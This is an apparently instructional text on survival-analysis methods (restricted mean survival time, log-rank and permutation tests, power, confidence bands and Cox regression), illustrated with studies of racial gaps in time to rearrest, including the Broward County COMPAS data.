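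Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, propose a measure that avoids both difficulties. The restricted mean is the average time free of the event up to a chosen cut-off, τ. A person with no rearrest by then counts as having τ free months. It equals the area under the survival curve:

RMST(τ) = ∫ S(t) dt, from 0 to τ

For the ten people, the area under the curve is a sum of rectangles. The curve stays at 1 for two months, at 0.90 for three, at 0.675 for four and at 0.54 for three, so the area up to month 12 is 2 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.62 = 9.02 months. On average, they spend about nine of the first twelve months without a rearrest.

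For the federal cohort, assuming a constant hazard within each interval of the table gives these approximate values:

| Average months before a first arrest, up to | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.4 | 15.7 | 28.6 | 42.7 |
| Black | 9.0 | 14.6 | 25.1 | 35.7 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

*A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* interprets such a difference as the average time gained up to the cut-off. Here, white prisoners average seven more months without an arrest over ten years, but only about twelve more days over one year. A researcher who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could therefore report a gap 17 times larger or smaller. This is a good reason to fix the cut-off in advance, as *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs* does in its definition.

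The restricted mean reflects differences in timing that a fixed-period rate misses. The imaginary groups A and B both had a two-year rearrest rate of 40%, but their restricted means over those two years are 16.7 and 19.6 months. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* explains that the difference in restricted means is a signed area, which can change sign if the curves cross. Crossing is a possibility to check when comparing Hispanic and white prisoners. A difference near zero may mean that the curves are close together throughout or that an early gap in one direction offsets a later gap in the other.

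The best measure depends on the decision. A parole office preparing for 1,000 white and 1,000 Black releases needs the difference in percentage points, which converts directly into a number of people. In this case, 56 more Black than white clients would have an arrest in the first year. A board deciding whether somebody who has gone five years without an arrest still needs supervision should look at the hazard from year six onward. The racial difference in that period is about one arrest a year for every 80 people, which is small in absolute terms even though the hazard ratio, 1.18, is almost the same as in the first year. The hazard ratio is better for a researcher who wants to know whether the disparity is concentrated in a particular period. The restricted mean suits questions about the total time people spend free of arrest, such as how long they have to find steady work before an arrest.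 If a study prints the underlying percentages for each group, readers can calculate the measures it doesn't report.

### Deaths and time back in prison

People who die cannot be arrested, so the federal percentages depend on how researchers handle deaths. For the 2005 cohort, Durose and colleagues removed everyone they knew to have died within five years, 1,595 of the 70,878 people in the sample. Fewer than a tenth of those deaths appeared in criminal records, and the rest came from a Social Security file. Including these people would have lowered the five-year arrest rate by about half a percentage point. A Kaplan-Meier analysis would instead keep them in the risk set until they died and count any arrest before then.

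By 2010, the Social Security file held only about 45% of the deaths known to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Mortality in a Multi-State Cohort of Former State Prisoners, 2010-2015* (Fernandez, Ennis and colleagues, 2022) used Census Bureau records to look for deaths among 478,000 people released in 2010. Within five years, 3.8% had died outside prison, with rates of 4.7% for white people and 3.0% for Black people. White people were also more likely to die in the first weeks. Unrecorded deaths therefore add more people to the white "never arrested" group than to the Black one, which exaggerates the gap in arrests.

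The exaggeration is probably small. In the extreme case, the 2008 figures still include everyone who died, at the death rates Fernandez and colleagues found, and none of those people had been arrested again before dying. Removing them would raise the five-year arrest rates to 75.9% for white prisoners and 81.0% for Black prisoners, and reduce the gap from 6.3 points to 5.2. But the half-point effect in the 2005 study implies that roughly half of the people who died had already been rearrested. On that assumption, the gap would shrink only to 6.1 points.

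Time in prison is harder to correct for. The federal percentages count all years since release, including any spent back in prison, and 61% of the 2008 cohort returned to prison within ten years. Many of those returns followed an arrest, after which the person no longer affects a curve of first arrests. But people sent back for a technical violation that doesn't appear in arrest records remain in the "never arrested" group while they are locked up. Other violations are recorded as arrests. About a quarter of prisoners in the 2005 cohort were arrested for a probation or parole violation within five years, so the event in these studies is broader than an arrest for a new crime.

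The hazards calculated above are therefore rates per year since release and may understate the rates per year of freedom. If, among people not yet arrested, Black people spent 10% of the second year in custody and white people 5%, their hazards while free would be 0.389 and 0.305, and the ratio would be 1.28 instead of 1.21. If white people spent more time in custody, the ratio would be lower than 1.21. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires the dates on which each person entered and left prison, which can't be recovered from the published percentages.

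## Testing for a difference and dating when it appears

Even if two groups have the same risk of rearrest, their survival curves will differ somewhat by chance. A significance test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

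The simplest test compares the two curves at one time, such as two years after release. Bland and Altman, in *The logrank test*, point out that this leaves out the rest of the curves. It also lets a researcher pick the time when the gap happens to be widest. The log-rank test instead uses every rearrest during follow-up.

### Observed and expected rearrests

The log-rank test compares the number of rearrests in a group with the number expected if both groups had the same hazard. The earlier Kaplan-Meier example has ten people, with rearrests in months 2, 5 and 9. We can add a second group of ten, in which police rearrest two people in each of those months and the other four are still free at month 12.

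In month 2, all 20 people are at risk and police rearrest three of them. Half of those at risk belong to the first group, so with equal hazards it should have half of the arrests, or 1.5. The later months work the same way, using whoever is still in the risk set:

| Month | At risk, first group | At risk, both groups | Rearrested, both groups | Expected in first group | Observed in first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
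| 2 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 1.36 | 1 |
| Total | | | 10 | 4.86 | 4 |

The first group has 0.86 fewer rearrests than expected. To judge whether that is a lot, we divide it by its standard error, which is the square root of the variance. Each month adds this much to the variance:

n₁n₂d(n − d) / (n²(n − 1))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two risk sets, n is their sum and d is the number of rearrests in both groups. The variances for the three months add up to 2.07, so z = −0.86/√2.07 = −0.60. A z-score beyond ±1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The p-value here is 0.55, so chance could easily explain the difference.

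The same counts give a rough hazard ratio. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, a guide for medical researchers, divides each group's observed events by its expected events to get a relative rate. *Meta‐Analysis Using Time‐to‐Event Data* uses the ratio of these two rates to recover hazard ratios from published trials. In the example, the rates are 6/5.14 = 1.17 for the second group and 4/4.86 = 0.82 for the first, so the hazard ratio is 1.42.

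That gap is larger than the one between Black and white prisoners in the federal data, but it is far from statistically significant because it is based on only ten arrests. With twenty times as many people in the same proportions, the hazard ratio would still be 1.42, but z would be −2.8 and p would be below 0.01.

The test adds up differences over the whole of follow-up, so an early gap in one direction can cancel a later gap in the other. For example, the imaginary groups A and B have equal two-year rearrest rates. By month 6, police have rearrested 300 people in group A, compared with about 162 expected if the hazards were equal, and z is almost 15. By month 24, they have rearrested 400, compared with 369 expected, and z has fallen to 2.2.

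This also happens in medicine. In *Detecting Early and Late Divergences in Survival Curves Using Nonparametric Effect Measures*, Langthaler, Ma and Beck (2026) reanalyze a trial of brain radiation for melanoma in which the log-rank p-value for survival was 0.89. The radiation group did slightly better at first and slightly worse later.

### Why testing every day produces false alarms

Testing for a gap on every day of follow-up raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a researcher runs the log-rank test for each day and reports the first day on which p falls below 0.05 as the day the gap appears. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one across hundreds of tests is higher than 5%.

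Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated two-group studies with no real difference between the groups and tested each one 100 times as the data came in. At least one test was significant in 37.6% of the studies. This false-alarm rate would have been over 99% if the tests had been independent. It was lower because each test reuses most of the data from the one before. The rate keeps rising with more tests and more data, and *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that it can reach 100% if the sample can grow without limit.

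Han and colleagues solve this problem for the Broward data by randomly shuffling the labels "Black" and "white" among people with the same COMPAS rating. They leave each person's follow-up time, and whether it ended in a rearrest, unchanged. The shuffled labels are unrelated to rearrest, so any gap between the shuffled groups is due to chance. They then calculate z for every day of follow-up and record only the largest absolute value.

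The 2,000 shuffles produce 2,000 of these maximum values, which show how far z moves from zero by chance when somebody checks it every day. The threshold for significance is the value that only about 5% of the maximums exceed. For the low-risk group, it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0047 on any single day, or a z of about 2.83 instead of the usual 1.96. A false alarm on any day requires the maximum to pass this threshold, so the chance of any false alarm during follow-up is at most 5%.

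The adjusted p-value is the share of maximums at least as large as the real one, counting the real one. The smallest possible p-value with 2,000 shuffles is therefore 1/2,001, or about 0.0005.

Han and colleagues' test detects a difference when z passes the threshold. They call the first day of follow-up on which this happens the "detectability onset".

Shuffling can be unreliable when people in one group leave observation sooner than people in the other, because the labels are then related to follow-up time even if the hazards of rearrest are equal. According to *Accurate Computation of Survival Statistics in Genome-wide Studies* (2013), this version of the log-rank test is valid only if both groups have the same probability of censoring. In practice the problem may be small. *More powerful logrank permutation tests for two-sample survival data* (2018) cites two sets of simulations in which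 shuffling worked well despite unequal censoring. In the Broward data, Han and colleagues also found no racial difference in returns to custody among people with the same rating.

Shuffling also requires a finished dataset. A county that updates its records monthly and wants to flag a gap as soon as it is clear would need another method. In *The Safe Logrank Test*, ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) developed a version of the log-rank test that keeps its false-alarm rate no matter how often someone checks the data or when they stop. The test requires a larger planned sample, although a study can often stop before reaching it.

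### The gap among low-risk defendants in Broward County

Han and colleagues analyzed the first period of freedom after the COMPAS screening for each of 8,690 Black and white defendants. The median time between release and the end of the records was 27 months. By comparing people with the same rating, they tested whether COMPAS accounts for all of the racial difference in the timing of rearrest.

| COMPAS rating | White: people | White: rearrested | Black: people | Black: rearrested | Crude hazard ratio | Adjusted p |
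|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,362 | 409 (17%) | 2,179 | 492 (23%) | 1.35 | 0.0005 |
| Medium | 799 | 252 (32%) | 1,538 | 547 (36%) | 1.16 | 0.41 |
| High | 396 | 147 (37%) | 1,416 | 563 (40%) | 1.09 | 0.66 |

The hazard ratios in the table are calculated from the shares rearrested, converted to cumulative hazards as before, and are not taken from the paper. They ignore any difference in how long the two groups were observed. They are close to the ratios of 1.32, 1.11 and 1.09 that ProPublica got in 2016 from a regression on the same county's records.

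Only the low-risk group shows a significant difference. None of its 2,000 shuffles produced a deviation as large as the real one, and z first passed the threshold on day 270, about nine months after release.

If more of the low-risk Black defendants scored 4, the top of the band, and more of the white defendants scored 1, the two groups could differ in time to rearrest even if people with the same score had the same risk. Han and colleagues therefore compared people only with others who had the same score, then combined the results. The difference was still significant, with an adjusted p of 0.033.

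They conclude that the gap does not come from the mix of scores, but the rise in the p-value from 0.0005 to 0.033 suggests that some of it does. Roughly, a p-value of 0.033 corresponds to a maximum z of about 3.0, while a hazard ratio of 1.35 should produce a z of about 4.5 by the end of follow-up. A z of 3.0 would fit a hazard ratio nearer 1.2 among people with identical scores.

Han and colleagues also tested whether errors in the scores could explain the result. They moved a random 10% of the low-risk Black defendants to the medium group and a random 10% of the medium-risk white defendants to the low group. They did this 100 times, and the difference was significant every time, with an adjusted p of at most 0.013.

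This test is easier to pass than it sounds. Removing Black defendants at random doesn't change the expected rearrest rate of those who remain, and adding about 80 white defendants from the medium group raises the white rate only from 17.3% to about 17.8%. The crude hazard ratio therefore falls from 1.35 to about 1.31.

Errors that aren't random could matter much more. Suppose COMPAS had wrongly given a low rating to 139 Black defendants who were later rearrested. Moving just those people, 6% of the group, to a higher rating would bring the Black rate down to 17.3% and remove the gap. Nothing in the data shows that COMPAS made such errors, but the check with random changes can't rule them out.

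### Detection at nine months and the start of the gap

Day 270 is when the difference between the two groups becomes detectable, and they may have begun to diverge earlier. An earlier abstract by Han and colleagues stated that disparities "emerge with a longer follow-up period", which suggests that the divergence itself began late. The current version uses more careful wording, describing a disparity that "becomes detectable after roughly nine months".

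The difference in wording is important because a gap that has existed since the first day also takes time to detect. If the hazard ratio is constant, the expected size of z is approximately

z ≈ ln(HR) × √(D × p(1 − p))

where D is the number of rearrests so far in both groups and p is one group's share of the people at risk. As D grows, so does z, even though the gap itself stays the same.

In the low-risk group, p is 0.48 and the crude hazard ratio is 1.35. For z to reach 2.83, D must be about 360, which is 40% of the group's 901 rearrests and 8% of its 4,541 people. If police had rearrested low-risk defendants at a steady rate over 27 months, the 360th rearrest would have come after about ten months. Han and colleagues did not report this figure, which is an approximation from the published counts. It is close to day 270, even though the calculation includes no change at nine months.

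The same approximation shows how much the detection date depends on the size of the gap:

| Constant hazard ratio from release | Rearrests needed to reach z = 2.83 | Approximate month in the low-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3,500 | Not reached |
| 1.2 | 970 | Not reached |
| 1.35 | 360 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 200 | 5 |
| 2.0 | 70 | 2 |

All five gaps in the table start on the day of release. A study with four times as many people would still need about 360 rearrests to detect a ratio of 1.35, but it would reach that number sooner, after about two and a half months. The detection date also depends on the threshold. With the uncorrected 1.96, the low-risk group would need only about 175 rearrests, and the gap would seem to appear in month five.

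Chance also affects the detection date, and a repeat of the study in an identical county could easily produce one several months earlier or later. The formula gives the expected z, but the actual value varies by about one point in either direction. With a constant ratio of 1.35, the chance that z is above the threshold is roughly 10% after 110 rearrests, 50% after 360 and 90% after 770.

Doctors run into the same difficulty when they ask how soon a drug starts to work. *Vericiguat and mortality in heart failure and reduced ejection fraction* dates the drug's benefit by the first time p fell below 0.05:

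| Cause of death | Median follow-up at detection | Deaths by then | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden cardiac death | 5.4 months | 21 | 0.40 |
| Any cardiovascular cause | 11.0 months | 335 | 0.80 |
| Heart failure | 16.8 months | 177 | 0.74 |

With half the patients in each group, the formula gives a z of about 2 (ignoring the sign) for each of the three rows. The drug may have started to prevent all of these deaths at the same time. The dates differ because each depends on how large the effect was and how quickly deaths accumulated.

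Another, more direct reason to doubt that the Broward gap began at nine months is that the z-score for day 270 uses only rearrests up to that day. If that score passes the threshold, the difference must have built up earlier. With 360 rearrests, for example, passing it would take about 200 rearrests of Black defendants, compared with the 173 expected under equal hazards. If the hazards had been equal for the first 360 rearrests and the ratio had then jumped to 1.35, the test would have needed about 940 rearrests to detect the difference, more than the group had.

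The result is evidence of a gap within the first nine months, but it doesn't show when in that period the gap began. After the first 40 rearrests in the low-risk group, only a hazard ratio of about 2.4 or more would be expected to pass the threshold, so a ratio of 1.35 in the first weeks would almost certainly go undetected. The data are consistent with either a gap present from the first day or one that opened gradually over several months.

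Either way, Han and colleagues advise researchers to follow people well beyond the first six months, because shorter studies lack the statistical power to find such disparities. However, the day-270 finding is not a good reason for a reentry program to wait until month nine to offer help.

### Groups with no significant difference

The medium-risk and high-risk groups had adjusted p-values of 0.41 and 0.66, but these values do not show that Black and white defendants in those groups had the same risk of rearrest. *Statistical significance and its critics* describes the error of treating a failure to find evidence against a claim as evidence for it, when the test may have had little chance of detecting a real effect.

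That chance is the test's power. The formula for z gives a rough estimate for each Broward group, using the threshold of 2.83 throughout:

| COMPAS rating | Rearrests | Chance of detecting a ratio of 1.35 | Chance of detecting a ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 901 | 95% | 46% |
| Medium | 799 | 88% | 35% |
| High | 710 | 68% | 21% |

The test has the least power in the high-risk group, partly because 78% of that group's members are Black. For a given number of rearrests, a comparison is most precise when the two racial groups are the same size.

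The test would probably have detected a ratio of 1.35 in the medium-risk group, so the lack of a significant result is some evidence against a ratio that large. It is weak evidence against a ratio of 1.2, which the test would miss about two times in three. Rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts are 1.00 to 1.35 for the medium-risk group and 0.91 to 1.31 for the high-risk group.

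Correcting for daily looks also costs power. On the crude figures, a single test at the end of follow-up would have put the medium-risk group close to the usual 0.05 threshold. A researcher who cares only about the total gap should plan one test at the end. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives a standard formula for the number of events to plan for:

D = (z for the significance threshold + z for the power)² / (ln(HR)² × p(1 − p))

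With two groups of equal size, a single test needs about 940 rearrests to have 80% power to detect a hazard ratio of 1.2. If the threshold for the z-statistic is 2.83, it needs about 1,600.

To show that a gap is negligible, Patra and Jha recommend deciding in advance which differences would be too small to matter, then using an equivalence test. In the usual version, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie inside the chosen limits. If a researcher had set those limits at hazard ratios of 0.80 and 1.25, neither Broward group would pass, because the approximate intervals are 1.02 to 1.31 for medium risk and 0.94 to 1.27 for high risk.

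The three p-values also do not show that the racial gap is larger among low-risk defendants. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 10* warns against comparing the significance of subgroup effects and recommends comparing their sizes directly. ProPublica did this in 2016, and the differences between the low-risk gap and the other two had p-values of 0.058 and 0.057. A similar comparison of the crude ratios from Han and colleagues gives p-values of about 0.14 for low against medium and 0.07 for low against high. The gap may well be concentrated in the low-risk group, but these data leave some doubt.

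### Better ways to date a gap

A study that aims to find when a gap appears should estimate its size in each period. One way is to calculate hazards by interval, as for the federal prisoners, but with shorter intervals, such as the first three months, the next three and the following six.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people leave jail, and in the first three months police rearrest 30 people from one and 40 from the other. The groups spend about 246 and 245 person-years at risk, so their hazards are 30/246 = 0.122 and 40/245 = 0.163 a year, a difference of 0.041. The standard error is √(30/246² + 40/245²) = 0.034, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.11. Reporting only that the difference was "not significant" would hide the possibility of an early gap, which could be almost as large as the first group's hazard.

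To show that a gap grew, the researcher has to compare the hazard ratios from the different intervals directly. A ratio that is not significant before six months may become significant afterward only because the later period contains more rearrests. If the low-risk Broward group had a ratio of 1.1 over its first 250 rearrests and 1.5 over the next 650, the z-score for the change would be about 2.1, so even this large increase would be barely significant.

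The researcher should choose the intervals before seeing the results. For example, the Broward data should not be split at day 270. The accumulated difference first passed the threshold on that day, so the ratio before the split would tend to be too high. The medical guide that explains relative rates also splits follow-up into periods, but describes the comparison of all periods together as the most important one. That is good advice when the question is whether a gap exists at all, because dividing the data makes every estimate less precise.

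Another method is to plot the difference between two survival curves with a band showing its uncertainty. The band is usually made of separate 95% intervals, one for each time point. Sachs, Brand and Gabriel (2022), in *Confidence bands in survival analysis*, tested this kind of band on a single survival curve, using 1,000 simulated samples of 200 people. The band contained the entire true curve in only 38.8% of the samples.

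A simultaneous confidence band is wide enough to contain the entire true curve in about 95% of samples. It can be only modestly wider than ordinary intervals. In a colon cancer trial, Sachs and colleagues estimated five-year survival at 51%, with an ordinary interval from 44% to 58% and a simultaneous one from 41% to 60%. They found free software for two common types of simultaneous band, but none for the type that performed best in simulations.

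Dating a racial gap requires a confidence band for the difference between two groups. *Survival analysis under non-proportional hazards* (2020) constructs bands for the difference between two survival functions and for the hazard ratio over time, but these are accurate only at a single time, not at all times jointly. *Confidence bands for multiplicative hazards models* uses resampling to construct simultaneous bands for hazard models, and argues that simultaneous bands are usually the right choice unless the question concerns one particular time.

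The first day on which such a band excludes zero is another detection date, and it too would come sooner in a larger study. But the band also shows how large the gap could have been before then. If the band at one month runs from −1 to +2 percentage points, the study does not rule out an early gap of two points.

The difference between survival curves is cumulative, so it can remain large long after the hazards have become equal. Separate plots of each interval show better when a gap is growing. *Visualizing Time-Varying Effect in Survival Analysis* combines several kinds of plot, including a landmark analysis, which splits follow-up at a chosen date and plots each part separately. In one cancer trial, the gap between the curves grew slowly and leveled off during the first 14 months, then widened sharply. In a recidivism study, the second part would include only people who had not been rearrested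 by the chosen date, so it would compare two groups that had already lost some of their highest-risk members.

Reading the date from a graph by eye is less reliable. *A Review of EMA Public Assessment Reports where Non-Proportional Hazards were Identified* (2024) did this for drugs whose benefits seemed delayed, and found that the curves separated between about two and nine months. The curves overlapped at first in some trials and crossed in others, so the start of a gap needs a different definition in each case.

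Langthaler and colleagues offer a test for early and late differences. One of its two measures is the probability that a randomly chosen person from one group has the event before a randomly chosen person from the other. With a constant hazard ratio of 1.35, the person from the higher-risk group would have the event first 57% of the time. The other measure compares the ordering before and after one group's median time to the event. This second measure won't work for low-risk defendants in Broward County, because fewer than a quarter of either racial group were rearrested, so neither group has an observed median. The method allows a split at an earlier point chosen in advance, but most of the later part would still fall after the records end.

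Hazards by interval are more practical for these data. ProPublica's files are public, so a researcher could calculate them for the low-risk group at three, six and twelve months. The earliest estimate would be imprecise. With 100 rearrests and a hazard ratio of 1.35, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.9 to 2.0.

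## Adjusting for other characteristics with Cox regression

Racial groups leaving jail may differ in age, criminal history and other characteristics that predict rearrest. Researchers can limit the comparison to people who share a characteristic, as Han and colleagues did with COMPAS scores, but the subgroups shrink with each added characteristic and soon become too small. Two sexes, five age bands and five levels of criminal history make 50 subgroups for each race. Cox regression, which David Cox published in 1972, estimates a hazard ratio for each characteristic while holding the others constant.

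### The model and its partial likelihood

The model multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor that depends on a person's characteristics, x₁, x₂ and so on:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The baseline, h₀(t), is the hazard of someone for whom every x is zero. It can have any shape, including a steep fall after release. Each coefficient β gives a hazard ratio, exp(β).

Butcher, Cissner and Jensen (2026), in *The Impact of Jail Reduction Strategies on Community Safety*, fitted this model to people booked into jail in New Orleans. Over one year, the coefficient for men was 0.51, so men's hazard of a new booking was exp(0.51) = 1.67 times that of women with the same other characteristics. The coefficient for white people was −0.39, so nonwhite people's hazard was exp(0.39) = 1.48 times that of white people. The ratios multiply, so a nonwhite man has about 2.5 times the hazard of a white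 woman with the same other characteristics. The model assumes that these ratios stay constant throughout follow-up, and researchers need to test that assumption.

Cox's method for estimating the coefficients is called partial likelihood. For each rearrest, it calculates the probability that police would rearrest that particular person, given that they rearrested one person in the risk set at that moment. This probability is the person's hazard divided by the total hazard of everyone in the risk set. The baseline hazard cancels out because it is a factor in both. The computer then multiplies these probabilities and searches for the coefficients that make the product as large as possible.

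Suppose three people from group A and three from group B are free. Police rearrest someone from B, then another person from B, then someone from A. If everyone has the same hazard, the probabilities that each rearrest would be of that particular person are 1/6, 1/5 and 1/4, and their product is 0.0083. If everyone in B has twice the hazard of those in A, the probabilities are 2/9, 2/7 and 1/5, and the product is 0.0127. The estimated hazard ratio is the one that makes the product largest, which is about 3.4 and gives a product of 0.0140.

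The calculation uses the order of the three arrests but not their dates. Arrests on days 10, 20 and 30 would give the same ratio as arrests on days 10, 300 and 700. A single Cox ratio therefore cannot show whether a gap opened in the first weeks or only later. When race is the only characteristic in the model, testing whether its coefficient is zero can be the same as running the log-rank test, so statistical software often prints that test with the Cox results.

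### Hazard ratios and probabilities

ProPublica's simplest Cox model of the Broward data, fitted to 10,314 defendants, contained only the COMPAS rating. The hazard ratio compared with a low rating was 3.5 for a high rating (95% confidence interval about 3.2 to 3.8) and 2.2 for a medium rating. ProPublica wrote that people with high scores were "3.5 times as likely to recidivate", but 3.5 is a ratio of hazards. The ratio between the shares rearrested by a given date is smaller.

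As with the federal prisoners, the conversion raises the low-rated group's survival to the power of the hazard ratio. If police rearrest 20% of that group, its survival is 0.80, and 0.80 to the power 3.5 is 0.46. Police therefore rearrest 54% of the other group, not the 70% (3.5 × 20%) that a reader might infer from "3.5 times as likely".

| Rearrested, lower-risk group | Rearrested, higher-risk group, if the hazard ratio is 3.5 | Ratio of the shares |
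|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 40% | 83% | 2.1 |

In the last row, taking the ratio as one of probabilities would give an impossible 140%.

The difference is smaller for modest ratios but still noticeable. ProPublica estimated that police rearrested 61.2% of high-rated men and 47.5% of high-rated women within two years. The men were 1.29 times as likely to have been rearrested by then, but their cumulative hazard was 1.47 times as high.

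Studies that use logistic regression report a third measure, the odds ratio. The odds are the share rearrested divided by the share not rearrested, so rearrest rates of 20% and 54% give an odds ratio of 4.7. A reader who wants to compare studies should first convert each result to the percentage rearrested by the same date.

### ProPublica's model with race and score

ProPublica then added race and an interaction between race and score, which lets the hazard ratio for a high score differ between racial groups. It included the interaction because, as *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains, a high score means something different for Black and white defendants if it raises their risk by different amounts.

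High-rated white defendants had 3.61 times the hazard of low-rated white defendants, and the ratio among Black defendants was 2.99. For medium compared with low ratings, the ratios were 2.32 for white defendants and 1.95 for Black defendants. The difference between 3.61 and 2.99 fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), but ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently among racial groups. D-Lab's *Bias in the algorithm*, a teaching guide, refits the model and also gets 3.61.

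The same coefficients also give the Black-to-white hazard ratio at each rating, which ProPublica paid less attention to. The coefficient for Black defendants, 0.279, applies to low scores, so the ratio there is exp(0.279) = 1.32. For high scores, we add the interaction, −0.190, and get exp(0.089) = 1.09. For medium scores, the interaction is −0.173 and the ratio is 1.11.

The table shows all six hazards as multiples of the hazard for low-rated white defendants:

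| COMPAS rating | White | Black | Black-to-white ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| Medium | 2.32 | 2.58 | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| High | 3.61 | 3.95 | 1.09 | 0.34 |

The approximate 95% confidence intervals for the three ratios are 1.17 to 1.49, 0.97 to 1.27 and 0.94 to 1.28. Only the low-rated group shows a clear gap, as in the analysis by Han and colleagues a decade later. The two results aren't independent, because both use the same county's records.

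The interaction that ProPublica reported and the larger racial gap among low-rated defendants are the same finding, so they don't count as separate evidence. Dividing 3.61 by 2.99 gives 1.21, and so does dividing 1.32 by 1.09. The first calculation shows that the score separates Black defendants less sharply than white defendants, and the second shows that the racial ratio is larger at low scores.

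In the last column, the difference between Black and white rearrest rates, per 100 defendants per year free, is about the same at every rating. The ratio is largest at low ratings because the white hazard there is small. The difference at high ratings is very uncertain, and the shares rearrested in Han and colleagues' cohort suggest it is smaller. Even so, the claim that the gap is concentrated among low-risk defendants depends partly on measuring it as a ratio.

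This matters for Han and colleagues' proposal to extend reentry services to low-risk defendants. The size of the low-risk group is a better argument for the proposal. If Black defendants in their cohort had been rearrested at the same rates as white defendants with the same rating, there would have been about 115 fewer rearrests in the low-risk group, 62 fewer in the medium-risk group and 37 fewer in the high-risk group.

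ProPublica also reported the score's concordance, which is the share of pairs of people whom it ranks in the right order, with the higher-scored person rearrested first. By this measure the score was about equally informative for both races, at 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. Concordance can be equal when the hazard ratios differ, because it also depends on how widely the scores are spread. Most white defendants were in the low band, while Black defendants were spread more evenly across the bands, so a pair of Black defendants was more likely to have different ratings.

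ProPublica found no significant interaction for violent recidivism. Northpointe objected that some people in those data had overlapping periods of freedom. ProPublica agreed, but found the error in only four of 10,985 cases and replied that removing them would not change the results.

### The low-risk gap after further adjustment

ProPublica's model compares people with the same rating but does not adjust for age, sex or charges, which can all differ between defendants in the low-risk group. Han and colleagues therefore fitted a Cox model to this group with additional demographic and charge characteristics. The Black-to-white hazard ratio was 1.25 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.43).

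In their cohort, police rearrested 17.3% of low-risk white defendants during follow-up. With a hazard ratio of 1.25, the figure for Black defendants with the same characteristics would be 21.1%, about four percentage points higher. At the ends of the confidence interval, the gap would be about 1.4 or 6.5 points.

Among people whom COMPAS rated low risk, the other recorded characteristics do not account for all of the racial gap. The score already reflects criminal history and other background information, so 1.25 is not the overall difference between Black and white people leaving jail. The ratio also does not show what causes the rest of the gap. Besides the unequal access to housing, work and services mentioned earlier, Han and colleagues name differences in enforcement as a possible cause.

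### Results from other places

In *Recidivism and Survival Time*, Jung, Spjeldnes and Yamatani (2010) followed 12,545 men for three years after their 2003 release from jail in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and 55.9% recidivated. Black men still recidivated sooner than white men in a Cox model that adjusted for age at release and length of stay in jail.

*New from Social Work Research Journal* (Social Work Blog, 2010) reports that the gap was about 12 percentage points after one year, 15.7 after two and 17.6 after three. A constant hazard ratio of about 1.6 would also widen the gap, so the increase does not show that the ratio rose. The data covered only returns to the Allegheny County Jail. If white men were more often jailed in other counties, the true gap would be smaller.

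Race also interacted with both covariates. Among Black men, longer jail stays were associated with earlier returns only when the stay exceeded six months. A single adjusted ratio for such a population averages over men for whom the racial gap may be quite different. The model also left out criminal history, so it compares men of the same age and length of stay who may have very different records.

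*Recidivism, Race, and Reentry Services among Local Jail Inmates* (Jung and Yamatani, 2009), an earlier version of the Allegheny study, reported three-year recidivism rates of 60.4% for Black inmates and 44.9% for white inmates, a ratio of cumulative hazards of 1.55. Jung and Yamatani found no racial difference among 140 people who had used the jail's reentry services, and concluded that the services had eliminated the disparity. The sample is too small to support this conclusion. Even if 50 of the 140 had returned to jail within the year of follow-up, a true hazard ratio of 1.55 would give an expected z of about 1.5, below the 1.96 needed for significance.

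*The Intersectional Effects of Race and Gender on Time to Reincarceration* (Berry, Kennedy and colleagues, 2020) studied 21,462 Black and white men and women over eight years. Black men returned to prison more often and sooner than white men, white women or Black women. The interaction of race and gender remained a strong predictor after adjustment for a range of risk factors. Because the study measured reincarceration rather than rearrest, its results also reflect decisions by courts and parole officers.

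Black men in that study had lower risk scores than the other groups on most variables except age at intake and marital status. Adjusting for the variables on which they had lower risk can widen the gap in rearrest. Suppose a risk factor doubles the hazard, and 60% of white men have it but only 40% of Black men. If Black men have 1.5 times the hazard of white men with the same risk factor, the unadjusted ratio at release is only 1.31, and adjustment raises it to 1.5.

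In Michigan, the gap depended on the event. Stone and Rydberg (2023), in *An Intersectional Analysis of the Association between Prior Offense Histories and Recidivism*, followed 11,081 Black and white people arrested for violent offenses in 2017, for up to six years:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new charge | 37.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 25.6% |
| New violent charge | 9.1% | 11.9% | 7.3% | 8.3% |

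Black and white men had almost the same hazard of any new charge, but Black men had a higher hazard of a new violent charge. The percentages for violent charges imply a ratio of about 1.33. For any new charge, Black women had a lower hazard than the other three groups, so combining men and women would have made Black people look less likely than white people to face a new charge.

These comparisons come from discrete-time models, which estimate the chance of a new charge in each month among people who have not yet had one. Stone and Rydberg say in their summary that the models control for criminal history, but their description of the models mentions only race and gender. The follow-up times are approximate because the records did not always give time in custody, so Stone and Rydberg subtracted half of a person's minimum sentence where they could find one.

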